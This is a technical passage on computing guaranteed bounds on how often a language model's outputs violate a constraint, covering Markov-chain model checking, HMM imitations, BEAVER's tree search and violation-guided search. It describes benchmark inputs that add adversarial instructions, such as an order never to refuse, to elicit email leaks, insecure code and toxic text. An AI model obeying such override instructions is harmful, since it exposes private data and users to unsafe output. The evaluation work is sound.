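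Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, shrink the chain by keeping only the most probable tokens at each step. Their program, LLMCHECKER, adds tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a maximum, and sends everything else to a single "rest" state. Storm's answer is exact for this reduced chain. But if each step keeps 90% of the probability, the texts that remain after ten tokens account for only 35% of the total. A result of zero for biased text would then leave the other 65% unchecked.

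*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) counts the discarded probability as unresolved and reports an interval. It tests small GPT-2 models that plan the steps for manufacturing a part, using a vocabulary of 53 tokens. The best-trained model almost always gave the same plan for a given part, so its chains averaged only 18 states. On average, its probability of producing a valid plan was between 0.974 and 1. For a version trained on 1% of the data, the chains averaged 934 states and still left 86% of the probability unresolved.

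These chains were small because the model was nearly certain of its output, not because it had a short memory. When the same program analysed a model that writes chemical formulas from a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, the chains averaged 13,150 states and took nearly nine minutes each to build and check.

### Exact answers about an imitation

An evaluator can also replace the language model with a simpler model that imitates it, usually a hidden Markov model. At every step, a hidden Markov model is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and that state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next hidden state. The combined calculation then tracks pairs of a hidden state and a checker state, and gives the exact P for the simpler model.

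GeLaTo (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023, *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*) fits a hidden Markov model to text sampled from GPT-2 and handles keyword constraints. Its successor, Ctrl-G (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024, *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*), accepts any constraint that a deterministic automaton can check. The largest experiment in the 2024 paper fitted a hidden Markov model with 32,768 hidden states to 5 million samples from a language model with 7 billion parameters. The amount of computation is proportional to n × m × h², where n is the length in tokens, m the number of transitions in the automaton and h the number of hidden states. With this model, 32 tokens and an automaton with five transitions require about 170 billion elementary operations, which a graphics processor can do in seconds.

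Both systems use the imitation to steer the language model. Before choosing each token, they multiply the language model's probability for each candidate by the imitation's probability that the constraint will hold if that candidate is chosen. A candidate that makes the constraint impossible gets a probability of zero, so every completed output satisfies the constraint. In tests of text editing, Ctrl-G satisfied the constraints every time, whereas GPT-4 did so in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions.

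This guarantee applies to the steered system, whose output distribution differs from the original model's, so it does not bound how often the original model would violate the constraint. A 100% success rate also does not show that the imitation's probabilities are accurate, because even a badly fitted imitation assigns zero probability to candidates that make the constraint impossible to satisfy.

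Evidence suggests that such imitations miss a lot. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a standard hidden Markov model gave almost the same next-word probabilities after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one", although "season" is much more natural after the first. They also proved that in such a model, the past can give at most the logarithm of the number of hidden states in information about the future. With 32,768 states the limit is 15 bits, slightly less than it takes to record one arbitrary token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000.

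Their improved version uses the language model's internal values to choose the probabilities of the hidden states. It predicts continuations better, especially the next few tokens, but the same limit on information applies. Ahmed and colleagues build a different imitation, which treats tokens near one sampled response as independent, and call their approach "exact inference in an approximate model". They also approximate the neural checker, so the result can differ from the true P for two reasons.

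To apply an exact answer about the imitation to the original, the evaluator has to bound the difference between the two models. Suppose that after every possible prefix, the probabilities the two models give to any set of next tokens differ by at most δ. Over n tokens, the models' values of P then differ by at most nδ. With δ = 0.001 and 32 tokens, if the imitation's P is 0.95, the original's P is between 0.918 and 0.982.

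Training does not provide such a δ, because it reduces only the average difference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in P to √(D/2), but a limit of 0.01 requires a D of at most 0.0002 for the whole response. The evaluator would also have to estimate D from sampled responses, and could instead run the checker on those responses to estimate P directly. Sun and Meel's error bound does not limit the difference in P either, because it compares their estimate with the hidden Markov model's value, not the language model's.

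### Chains learned from recorded runs

The same caution applies when an evaluator learns a Markov chain from records of a system. Suppose the evaluator doesn't know the probabilities in the "bb" example and estimates them from 1,000 recorded letters. About 125 of those letters will be b, so the estimate of how often b follows b has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The probability of no "bb" in ten letters is 0.830 at the low end of that range (22%) and 0.719 at the high end (38%). A model checker would calculate a single number from the estimates, to as many decimal places as the user wants, but that precision would not reflect the error in the estimates.

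Missing transitions are worse. If a state leads to a failure once in 10,000 visits, 1,000 recorded visits have a 90% chance of containing no such failure. In that case, the learned chain gives the transition a probability of zero, and the tool may report that the failure is impossible.

A valid approach is to compute a confidence interval for each transition probability, dividing the total error probability among the intervals, and then find the lowest and highest P that the intervals allow. These two values form a confidence interval for P, not deterministic bounds. The approach assumes that the recorded system is a Markov chain with the chosen states.

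### Testing whether a system qualifies

The evaluator should first identify the model's state, which is all the input it uses to calculate the next probabilities. A text predictor that uses only the last two words has a million possible states with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 2.5 billion with a vocabulary of 50,000. A transformer that uses the last 1,000 tokens also has a finite number of possible states, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it has about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰.

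A shorter summary of the past is sufficient only if all histories with the same summary lead to the same next-token probabilities. The evaluator can test this by running the system on pairs of histories with the same summary. One pair with different probabilities rules out an exact answer based on that summary, as with the coach and the employee if the summary keeps only the last three words. Agreement on a thousand pairs doesn't prove that the summary is sufficient, so a guarantee has to come from the system's design, such as code that reads only the last two words.

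The checker must also be small enough for an exact answer. Checks for word lists, length limits, date formats and counts up to a fixed maximum usually need few states, but neural classifiers are generally too large.

If both conditions hold, the remaining constraint is size. The number of combined states is at most the number of model states times the number of checker states, and memory use depends on how many transitions leave each combined state. At 16 bytes per transition, ten million combined states with ten transitions each need about 1.6 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. To test the program before relying on its result, the evaluator can run it with a length limit of three or four tokens and compare its answer with one computed by listing every possible response.

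## Bounding the probability by searching the tree of outputs

A large language model has too many states for an exact calculation, because almost every prefix needs its own state. But some prefixes are far more probable than others. If a few hundred responses account for most of the probability, an evaluator can find them, run the checker on each and leave the rest unclassified. The probabilities of the classified responses then give lower and upper bounds on P.

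BEAVER, a program by Suresh and colleagues, works this way. Its first version, from December 2025, relied on prefix-closed constraints, but the November 2026 version accepts any checker.

### The tree and its two bounds

BEAVER stores responses as a tree. The root is the empty response and each branch adds one token, so every node represents a prefix. A node's probability is the probability of its prefix. In the toy model, the prefix `ls -la` has probability 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36.

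The search starts with only the root. To expand a node, the program runs one forward pass on its prefix and adds a child for every possible next token. A child that adds the end marker is a complete response, which the checker can classify without another forward pass.

Nodes without children are leaves, and each leaf belongs to one of three groups:

- passed: complete responses that satisfy the constraint
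- failed: complete responses that violate it
- unresolved: unfinished prefixes, and complete responses that the checker has not yet read

The bounds on P follow from the groups:

lower bound = total probability of the passed leaves,

upper bound = lower bound + total probability of the unresolved leaves.

The lower bound is the probability of passing if everything unresolved fails, and the upper bound is the probability if it all passes. Before the first forward pass, the root is unresolved, so the bounds are 0 and 1.

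At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved leaf. If the leaf is a complete response, the checker classifies it. Otherwise BEAVER expands it. The search stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above the tolerance ε, or earlier if the budget of forward passes runs out. An input is then risky if the upper bound is below the threshold τ, safe if the lower bound has reached τ, and open if τ lies between the bounds.

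### The toy model, step by step

Suresh and colleagues run the search on the toy model with a tolerance of 0.08.

| Step | Leaf taken | Probability | Action | Forward passes so far | Bounds on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | 1.00 | expand | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | `ls` | 0.60 | expand | 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls -la` | 0.36 | expand | 3 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | `ls -la`, complete | 0.30 | pass | 3 | 0.30 to 1 |
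| 5 | `ls`, complete | 0.18 | pass | 3 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 6 | `echo` | 0.15 | expand | 4 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 7 | `rm` | 0.12 | expand | 5 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 8 | `echo ~` | 0.10 | expand | 6 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 9 | `rm -rf` | 0.10 | expand | 7 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 10 | `echo ~`, complete | 0.10 | pass | 7 | 0.58 to 1 |
| 11 | `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | expand | 8 | 0.58 to 1 |
| 12 | `rm -rf /home`, complete | 0.09 | fail | 8 | 0.58 to 0.91 |

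The most probable unresolved leaves are now `ls -R` and `ls -la .`, at 0.06 each, so the search stops after eight forward passes. P lies between 0.58 and 0.91. The input is open at a threshold of 0.9, because the upper bound is just above it.

The gap of 0.33 is four times the tolerance because the tolerance limits each unresolved leaf separately, and the gap is the sum of eight small leaves.

Four of the eight are complete responses: `echo` (0.05), the empty response (0.03), `rm` (0.02) and `rm -rf` (0.01). BEAVER does not classify them because their probabilities are below the tolerance, but doing so would take only four calls to the checker and no forward passes. The bounds would become 0.66 and 0.88, and the input would count as risky. An evaluator with a fast checker should classify every complete leaf before reporting the result.

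### Checking prefixes early

The run uses three of its eight forward passes on commands that begin with `rm`, although no continuation can make them acceptable. Because this constraint is prefix-closed, the program can also run the checker on unfinished prefixes.

With early checking, `rm` and `chmod` fail as soon as the first forward pass produces them. The upper bound drops to 1 − 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.83, which makes the input risky. The search no longer expands `rm`, `rm -rf` or `rm -rf /home`, so it finishes after five passes instead of eight. Reading the two remaining complete leaves raises the lower bound from 0.58 to 0.66.

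Early checking can give false bounds when the constraint is not prefix-closed, as with the date format. Suppose a model always writes a valid date and begins with "2024" 40% of the time. Counting "2024" as a failure because it is not yet a complete date would lower the upper bound to 0.6 or less, although P is 1.

The evaluator can choose which prefixes to test, because skipping a test loosens the bounds but keeps them valid. Suresh and colleagues test for toxicity after every token. For insecure code, they test at the end of each line and whenever a simple text pattern matches. For leaked email addresses, they test only the complete response.

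### Why the bounds always hold

The proof of soundness needs four steps.

1. A forward pass divides a prefix's probability among its continuations without losing any. For example, the 0.36 of `ls -la` splits into 0.30 for ending there and 0.06 for continuing with a dot. Repeating this up to the length limit shows that a prefix's probability equals the total probability of all complete responses that begin with it.
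2. An expansion adds a child for every token. Each complete response is therefore either a leaf itself or a continuation of exactly one unfinished leaf, so the tree counts it once.
3. The lower bound adds up only responses that the checker has passed. Since P is the total for all passing responses, the lower bound cannot exceed it.
4. A passing response is either among the passed leaves or somewhere in the unresolved group. The upper bound counts both groups in full, so it cannot be below P.

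Expanding a node does not change the bounds, because its children have the same total probability as the node itself. The bounds change only when the checker reaches a verdict, which either raises the lower bound or reduces the upper one. An evaluator can therefore look at the result after every pass and stop when the bounds are tight enough, without the loss of coverage that repeated looks cause with an ordinary confidence interval.

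Given enough time, a search with a length limit and a tolerance of zero ends with both bounds equal to P. Without a length limit, the gap between the bounds still shrinks toward zero if responses end with probability 1.

None of the four steps depends on the order in which the program expands nodes, so the bounds are valid for any order, though a poor one wastes forward passes.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

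In the December 2025 version, Suresh and colleagues described BEAVER's rule of expanding the most probable leaf as a practical heuristic. They have since proved that the rule is optimal among searches that start from the root, expand one unfinished prefix per forward pass and classify complete responses without a pass. For any tolerance ε, no such search can bring every unfinished leaf down to a probability of at most ε in fewer passes.

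The program makes one pass for each unfinished prefix whose probability is above ε. In the toy model with ε = 0.08 there are eight such prefixes, and the table shows the program expanding each once.

The proof relies on the fact that a prefix is at least as probable as anything that extends it. If a search has not expanded some prefix with a probability above ε, then that prefix or a shorter one on the path to it is still an unfinished leaf above ε, so the search has not reached the tolerance. Every search must therefore expand all prefixes with a probability above ε. BEAVER's rule expands only these, because it expands leaves in decreasing order of probability and stops when the next leaf is at or below ε.

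By the same argument, after any fixed number of passes, the most probable unfinished leaf under BEAVER's rule is no more probable than the one left by any other search.

Neither result implies that the gap will be as small as possible. Suppose the first forward pass gives token A a probability of 0.5, token B 0.4 and the end marker 0.1. The response always ends after B, while A leads to dozens of equally likely continuations. With two passes, BEAVER expands the root and A. It can classify only the empty response, so the gap is 0.9. A search that expanded B instead could also classify the response B, which has a probability of 0.4, leaving a gap of 0.5. BEAVER still does better by the theorem's measure, since its most probable unfinished leaf has a probability of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the other search.

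Choosing B requires a reason to expect that the response will end there, and the probabilities of A and B do not provide one. Suresh and colleagues tried two other rules, one that picks leaves at random in proportion to their probability and one that favours parts of the tree where the search has already found violations. Both took 1.3 to 2.4 times as many passes to reach the same tolerance. The theorem predicts that they would take more, so this result does not show which rule gives the smallest gap for a given budget.

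The theorem's minimum of eight passes applies when the checker reads only complete responses. The toy search can finish in five because it checks responses before they are complete.

### The cost of a tolerance

The search takes fewer than L/ε forward passes when responses are limited to L tokens. Each response has at most one prefix of a given length, so the probabilities of all prefixes of that length add up to at most 1, and fewer than 1/ε of them can have a probability above ε. A prefix that still needs expanding has between 0 and L − 1 tokens, so there are L possible lengths.

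| Tolerance ε | Limit for responses of up to 32 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,200 passes |
| 0.001 | 32,000 passes |
| 0.0001 | 320,000 passes |

The vocabulary size does not appear in the formula. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has the same limit as the toy model at the same length and tolerance, although it has vastly more possible responses.

A search can come close to the limit. Suppose a model picks its first token uniformly from 999 options, and each option determines the rest of a 32-token response. Every nonempty prefix then has a probability just over 0.001, so a search with a tolerance of 0.001 expands the root and 31 prefixes for each of the 999 responses, or 30,970 in total. The search classifies every response, so it gives P exactly. For most models, the search needs far fewer passes than the limit, but a search with few passes can also leave a wide gap between the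 bounds on P.

### Adding pruned probability to the upper bound

The memory needed depends on the size of the vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens and a budget of 2,500 passes, the tree could grow to 375 million nodes. Suresh and colleagues estimate one kilobyte per node, so a tree of that size would take up 375 gigabytes.

BEAVER therefore discards the least probable parts. At each expansion it keeps at most 500 next tokens, and no more than it needs to cover 99% of the probability. It also caps the number of unresolved leaves and drops the least probable ones when there are too many. The program adds the probability of everything it drops to a running total, and the upper bound includes that total:

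upper bound = passed + unresolved + pruned.

The lower bound does not change. The result is still sound because the upper bound treats every dropped response as if it passed.

Suppose the program keeps only the three most probable first tokens of the toy model, `ls`, `echo` and `rm`. It drops `chmod`, `cat` and the empty response, which have a total probability of 0.13. Early checking can still fail `rm` but not `chmod`, which is no longer in the tree, so the upper bound is 0.88 instead of 0.83. However long the search continues, the gap cannot fall below 0.13.

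Unlike the top-k and top-p decoding settings, these cut-offs do not change what the deployed model can produce, so rescaling the remaining probabilities would give false bounds.

As with the reduced Markov chains, the losses can build up over a long response. Discarding a full 1% at every forward pass would lose 28% of the probability after 32 tokens. In the tests by Suresh and colleagues, the average loss was at most 2.4% on any task.

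### Searching only for violations

When violations are rare, BEAVER uses most of its forward passes on harmless responses. To find a violation with a probability of one in a million, it first has to expand every unfinished prefix more probable than that.

Nazeri and colleagues search only for violations, which gives a lower bound on the violation probability p. Their method requires violations to be permanent, meaning that every continuation of a violating prefix is also a violation. Each time the program finds a violating prefix, it adds the prefix's probability to the bound and does not search beneath it. This ensures that no response is counted twice, so the bound cannot exceed p, even if the program has explored only a tiny part of the tree.

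On the toy model, the first forward pass finds `rm` and `chmod`, so p is at least 0.17 and, equivalently, P is at most 0.83. This pass is enough to show that the input is risky.

For real models, Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal values to decide where to search. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the same request from an unrestricted model. They then run the model under test on both sets, average its internal values over each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference gives a direction from harmless text toward harmful text.

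Each unfinished prefix gets a score:

score = probability × (similarity to the harmful direction + b / length).

The similarity is a sum over the model's layers, each of which contributes a number between −1 and 1. The constant b gives short prefixes a bonus, so the search does not abandon a branch just because its first few tokens look harmless.

Suppose the bracket is 0.1 for `ls -la` and 2 for `cat`. Their scores are then 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.036 and 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, so the program expands `cat` first, even though `ls -la` is about seven times as probable.

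The program uses half its budget to expand the prefixes with the highest scores, considering only the K most probable next tokens for each. It uses the other half to complete promising prefixes, repeatedly adding the most probable token until the text violates the constraint or reaches the length limit.

A badly chosen direction makes the search less productive, but the bound still holds because it uses only the model's probabilities and the checker's verdicts. Nazeri and colleagues expect that larger models may have more complex internal values, which would make a single direction a worse guide.

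The implementation can still break the guarantee. If the program rescales probabilities after keeping the top K tokens, the bound applies to a model that decodes with the same cut-off. In the toy model with K = 3, rescaling would raise `rm` from 0.12 to 0.138, which is too high for the unrestricted model. The program must also count each violating prefix only once. The published pseudocode for the second half of the search does not remove a prefix after counting it, so following it literally could count the same responses repeatedly.

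A lower bound on p can show that an input is risky, but not that it is safe. On the four prompts for which sampling found no violations, Nazeri and colleagues usually obtained a positive bound with the same number of tokens, but the highest was only about one in a million. Such a bound proves that the model can violate the constraint, but the true rate could be one in a million or one in a hundred. Counting the harmless responses in the same tree would give an upper bound on p, but a search for suspicious and improbable text finds few of them.

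### Earlier searches in medicine, circuits and programs

Researchers used the same kind of search on Bayesian networks in the early 1990s. In *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (Henrion, 1991), the network covers 576 diseases, each present or absent. There are about 10¹⁷³ possible combinations, but patients rarely have more than a few diseases at once, so a small number of combinations accounts for most of the probability.

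Henrion's program, TopN, starts with no diseases and adds them one at a time. It calculates an upper and a lower limit for each unexplored group of combinations, then expands the group with the largest difference between the two. BEAVER's rule does the same in a simpler setting. An unresolved prefix with a probability of 0.36 may add between 0 and 0.36 to P, so the most probable unresolved prefix also has the largest possible error.

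TopN's calculation is harder than BEAVER's because it requires the probability of each disease given the patient's symptoms. That probability depends on a total over all combinations of diseases, including those TopN has not examined. Henrion bounds the unexamined part with theorems about how diseases combine to cause symptoms. BEAVER needs no such theorems because a language model gives the probability of each prefix directly.

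In some of Henrion's test cases, the bounds were so wide that he called them "quite useless". Yet estimates based only on the combinations that TopN had examined differed from the exact answers by about 1% on average.

This kind of estimate is not a guarantee. After BEAVER's run on the toy model without early checking, responses with a total probability of 0.58 have passed and responses with a total probability of 0.09 have failed. Using the share that passed to estimate P gives 0.58/0.67, or about 0.87, which is too high because P cannot exceed 0.83.

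*The use of conflicts in searching Bayesian networks* (Poole, 1993) gives almost the same two bounds as BEAVER. Poole's program assigns values to a network's variables one at a time and keeps the unfinished assignments in a queue. For any statement about the variables, the lower bound is the probability of the finished assignments that make it true. The upper bound adds the probability of everything in the queue. Poole also suggested stopping as soon as an unfinished assignment determines whether the statement is true, which corresponds to early checking, and not generating assignments below a probability threshold, which corresponds to the tolerance.

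Poole recommended the method for systems in which one outcome is nearly certain at each step. One of his examples is a circuit with 5,000 gates. Each gate works with a probability of 0.99999 and can fail in two ways, so there are 3⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible cases. The case in which all the gates work has a probability of about 95%, and adding the 10,000 cases with exactly one fault brings the total to 99.9%. When the probabilities are less extreme, the search becomes very inefficient.

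His paper also gives bounds for conditional probabilities, such as the share of responses mentioning a password that also reveal it. Suppose the search has found responses that mention a password with a total probability of 0.02, of which 0.01 belongs to responses that reveal it, and another 0.02 is unresolved. Counting all the unresolved responses as mentioning the password without revealing it gives the lower bound, 0.01/0.04 = 25%. Counting them all as revealing it gives the upper bound, 0.03/0.04 = 75%. The gap is 50 percentage points, even though only 2% of the total probability is unresolved, because responses that mention a password are rare.

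*Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs* (Sankaranarayanan, Chakarov and Gulwani, 2013) bounds probabilities for programs that make random choices, such as software for medical decisions or robot arms. The method examines a finite number of paths through a program. For each path, it computes an interval for the probability that the program takes that path and a given statement about the program holds. It adds up these intervals, then adds the total probability of the unexamined paths to the upper bound. If the examined paths cover 95% of the probability and their intervals add up to between 0.60 and 0.62, the answer for the whole program lies between 0.60 and 0.67. Computing each path's contribution is easier for a language model, because each complete response has a single calculated probability and either satisfies the statement or does not.

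### When no single response is probable

Poole's warning about less extreme probabilities also applies to language models. Suppose a model writes 20 fair random binary digits and then ends its response. The constraint requires an even number of 1s, so P is exactly one half. The first 19 digits never determine whether the response meets the constraint, because the last digit can always change the result.

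With a tolerance of 0.001, the search fails just as it does on the model that writes 30 digits. A prefix of d digits has probability 1/2ᵈ, so the search expands every prefix of up to nine digits, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 forward passes. None of the 1,024 unresolved leaves is a complete response, so the bounds are still 0 and 1.

Reducing the tolerance helps only when it falls below 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. BEAVER expands all shorter prefixes before it reaches the end of any response, so the bounds do not change during the first 1,048,575 passes. They then close gradually and meet at one half after 2,097,151 passes in total.

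This is an extreme case of the difference between reaching a tolerance and reducing the gap. After 1,048,576 passes, a search that followed each response to its end before starting another would have classified half of all responses, leaving a gap of 0.5, while BEAVER would have classified one response and its gap would still be almost 1.

Much the same can happen with ordinary text. If a polite refusal involves ten choices between two equally likely synonyms, it has 1,024 possible wordings, each with a probability of about 0.00098. With a tolerance of 0.001, the search stops before it can count any of them as passing, even if all of them are harmless. Suresh and colleagues had this problem when they verified the answers of models that reason before responding. For one model, 301 of the reasoning texts ended in a decision to refuse, but the search could certify as safe only one of the answers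 that followed.

The problem affects the lower bound on P more than the upper bound. One violating prefix can rule out all its continuations, but the checker can't pass a response that avoids a banned word until the response is complete. Suppose a model begins with a banned word 20% of the time and otherwise writes the refusal in one of 1,024 wordings. The first forward pass lowers the upper bound to 0.8, which makes the input risky at a threshold of 0.9. If the banned word appears only 5% of the time, P is 0.95 and the input is safe at the same threshold. But a search with a tolerance of 0.001 ends with bounds of 0 and 0.95, so it can't determine whether the input is safe or risky.

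## Sampling and tree search on the same computing budget

Real inputs can fall anywhere between the toy model, where a few forward passes nearly settle the answer, and a refusal with 1,024 equally likely wordings. Suresh and colleagues measured how far a search gets in practice by running BEAVER on five open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

### Verdicts on three tasks

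Each task has 300 inputs, and each input combines a request with adversarial instructions, such as an order never to refuse. The privacy task lists five people with their email addresses and asks for a sixth person's address. A response fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The code task asks for the next lines of a C or C++ program that breaks off just before an insecure line, and a rule-based detector checks the continuation. The toxicity task gives the beginning of a sentence, and a classifier scores the model's completion.

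Responses stopped at 16 tokens on the privacy task and at 32 on the code and toxicity tasks. The search had a tolerance of 0.01 and a budget of 500 passes per input for privacy, and a tolerance of 0.001 and a budget of 2,500 passes per input for the other two. The risk threshold was 0.9 for all three tasks.

Suresh and colleagues gave the same budgets to a sampling baseline, which draws complete responses at temperature 1 and stops once it reaches a verdict. Each row below combines 1,500 verdicts from all five models.

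| Task | Method | Risky | Safe | Open | Mean passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | search | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 |
| Privacy | sampling baseline | 769 | 635 | 96 | 250 |
| Insecure code | search | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 |
| Insecure code | sampling baseline | 485 | 126 | 889 | about 1,700 |
| Toxicity | search | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 |
| Toxicity | sampling baseline | about 130 | about 200 | 1,172 | about 2,400 |

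Sampling and tree search give nearly the same verdicts on privacy, but tree search needs 13 times fewer passes. This is because a model usually has only a few likely addresses, and the search visits each one once while sampling draws the same ones repeatedly. For every model, the mean gap between the search's upper and lower bounds was at most 0.043.

Pooled across the five models, the search found 7.6 times as many risky inputs as the baseline on toxicity. For Gemma-3-12B, the search found 281 and the baseline found 52. For Qwen3-30B, the search found 93 and the baseline found 4. The mean gap ranged across models from 0.22 to 0.39 for the search and from 0.34 to 0.98 for the baseline.

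The search left the most inputs unresolved on insecure code (46%), even though it used about twice as many passes there as on toxicity. The baseline did worst on toxicity, leaving 78% unresolved. A model's results on one task were a poor predictor of its results on the other. For example, Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky inputs on toxicity (54) but had 103 on insecure code.

A search on either of the longer tasks took about two minutes per input. With 32 searches running at once, all 300 inputs of a task took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or on two processors for the largest model.

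### What the sampling baseline ignores

The baseline computes its bounds from the exact probabilities of the responses it draws, rather than from a confidence interval. It adds a response's probability to the lower bound if the response passes and subtracts it from the upper bound if the response fails, counting each distinct response only once.

Suppose four draws from the toy model give `ls -la`, `ls`, `ls -la` again and `rm -rf /home`. The baseline's lower bound is 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48, and its upper bound is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for three passes in four draws runs from 0.19 to 0.99. The baseline's bounds are narrower here because two responses account for almost half the probability. Like the search's bounds, they hold with certainty, and chance affects only their width.

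When every individual response is improbable, sampling barely tightens the baseline's bounds. Suppose a model starts with a banned word half the time and then continues in one of a billion equally likely ways. With 2,500 passes, the baseline can draw 78 responses of 32 tokens, and about 39 of them will fail. Each failed response has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so together they lower the upper bound by about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Seeing 39 failures in 78 draws is enough to be confident that the input is risky, but the baseline's bounds are still too wide to show it.

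With early checking, the search settles this input in one pass, because it rules out the banned word and every continuation at once. The baseline subtracts only the probability of complete responses. This probably explains most of the difference on toxicity, where BEAVER runs the classifier on every prefix. For Gemma-3-12B, the mean lower bounds were almost equal, at 0.031 for BEAVER and 0.020 for the baseline, while the mean upper bounds were 0.317 and 0.954. A fairer baseline would subtract the probability of each failed response's shortest violating prefix.

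### Searching for violations when they are rare or common

Suresh and colleagues also wrote their own implementation of the method of Nazeri and colleagues, which searches only for violations. They ran it on the first 50 inputs of two tasks, allowing it as many passes on each input as BEAVER had used. The table shows how many inputs each method found to be risky.

| Task and model | BEAVER | Sampling baseline | Search for violations only |
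|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, Qwen3-4B | 19 | 17 | 12 |
| Insecure code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 17 | 13 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 47 | 8 | 20 |

The search for violations beat the baseline on toxicity. This fits the explanation above, because the search also counts a whole violating prefix at once. It cannot show that an input is safe, so it left 30 to 44 of the 50 inputs undecided, compared with 3 to 21 for BEAVER. It also exceeded its computing budget by 10% to 80%, because scoring the possible next tokens takes extra passes through the model.

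The test checks whether violations make up more than 10% of the output, but Nazeri and colleagues designed the method to find a positive lower bound on the probability of violations too rare to sample. In their experiments, with responses of up to 128 tokens, the search usually gave the better lower bound when sampling found no violations. On one request, the search found an opening token that led the model to give violating answers but was so improbable that a small sample would almost certainly miss it.

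When violations were common, sampling gave the higher lower bound instead. On one request to Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, 8.6% of the sampled responses were harmful, and the 95% interval for p was 2.4% to 20.7%. The search's lower bound was 4 × 10⁻⁹, about six million times lower than the interval's lower limit. On another request, 10% of the responses were harmful and the interval's lower limit was 2.7%, while the search's bound was 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

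Both results can be correct because there are many ways to word a harmful response, and each long response adds almost nothing to the search's bound.

The bound from tree search can therefore depend more on the search settings than on the model. For one request at temperature 1.0, Nazeri and colleagues raised the number of next tokens they considered from 10 to 20, and the bound rose from 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. Considering more tokens changes the decoding distribution slightly, but that is unlikely to account for a 17-billionfold increase.

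A search works much better when the violations are concentrated in a few responses, as with memorised text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model given 50 tokens of a book continues with the next 50 almost word for word. Their program keeps the 20 most probable prefixes at each step and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens. At the end it has up to 800 continuations with their exact probabilities under top-k decoding with k = 40. Adding up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original text gives a lower bound on the probability of near-verbatim continuation.

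For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the bound for Llama 2 7B was about 0.01, which is 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. The search took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, none of which was a near copy. Cooper and colleagues estimate that reliable sampling would take about 100,000 draws for a passage that the model reproduces once in a thousand attempts.

The search works because a 50-token response can have a probability of 0.001 only if its tokens have an average probability of about 0.87 (the geometric mean). Such a response almost always uses the most probable next token, so it is easy to find. If no near copy survives the cuts, the lower bound is zero, even though the true probability may be higher. The program can also calculate an upper bound, but Cooper and colleagues found it too loose to use in most cases.

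### Comparing the search with a confidence interval

The BEAVER experiments do not show how the search compares with ordinary sampling, because their baseline ignores how often responses pass. The comparison below is a new calculation from the figures that Suresh and colleagues published.

Suppose 6 of 20 responses to an input pass. If P were 0.9 or more, the chance of 6 or fewer passing would be at most about 2 in 10 billion. An evaluator can therefore call the input risky with far more than 95% confidence, even after dividing the 5% error allowance among 1,500 verdicts. Generating the 20 responses takes at most 640 forward passes.

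This example is close to the toxicity results for Gemma-3-12B, whose average P was at most 0.32. The search used 595 passes per input and the baseline used 2,166, yet the baseline left 248 of the 300 inputs unresolved. An ordinary interval would probably have resolved most of them with 20 draws each. The factor of 7.6 therefore comes from comparing the search with a weak form of sampling, and it greatly overstates the search's advantage over a confidence interval.

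Sampling also takes little compute for the most extreme inputs. When P is 0.9 or more, the first two responses both fail at most 1% of the time, so two failures in two draws are enough for a risky verdict at 95% confidence. A safe verdict takes at least 29 draws without a violation, or up to 928 passes at 32 tokens per response. Inputs near the threshold need many more draws. If P is 0.95, an evaluator needs roughly 250 draws, or 8,000 passes, to have about a 90% chance of showing that P is above 0.9.

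The width of the result matters to an evaluator who wants to know P rather than just reach a verdict. Suresh and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with three tolerances and recorded the mean gap at each. The last two columns of the table below show how many 32-token draws the same number of forward passes would allow, and how wide a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from those draws would be if about half of them passed.

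| Task | Tolerance | Mean passes | Mean gap of the search | Draws | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 6 | 0.76 |
| Insecure code | 0.001 | 1,160 | 0.247 | 36 | 0.34 |
| Insecure code | 0.0001 | 6,125 | 0.153 | 191 | 0.15 |
| Toxicity | 0.01 | 82 | 0.268 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity | 0.001 | 561 | 0.224 | 17 | 0.49 |
| Toxicity | 0.0001 | 4,068 | 0.178 | 127 | 0.18 |

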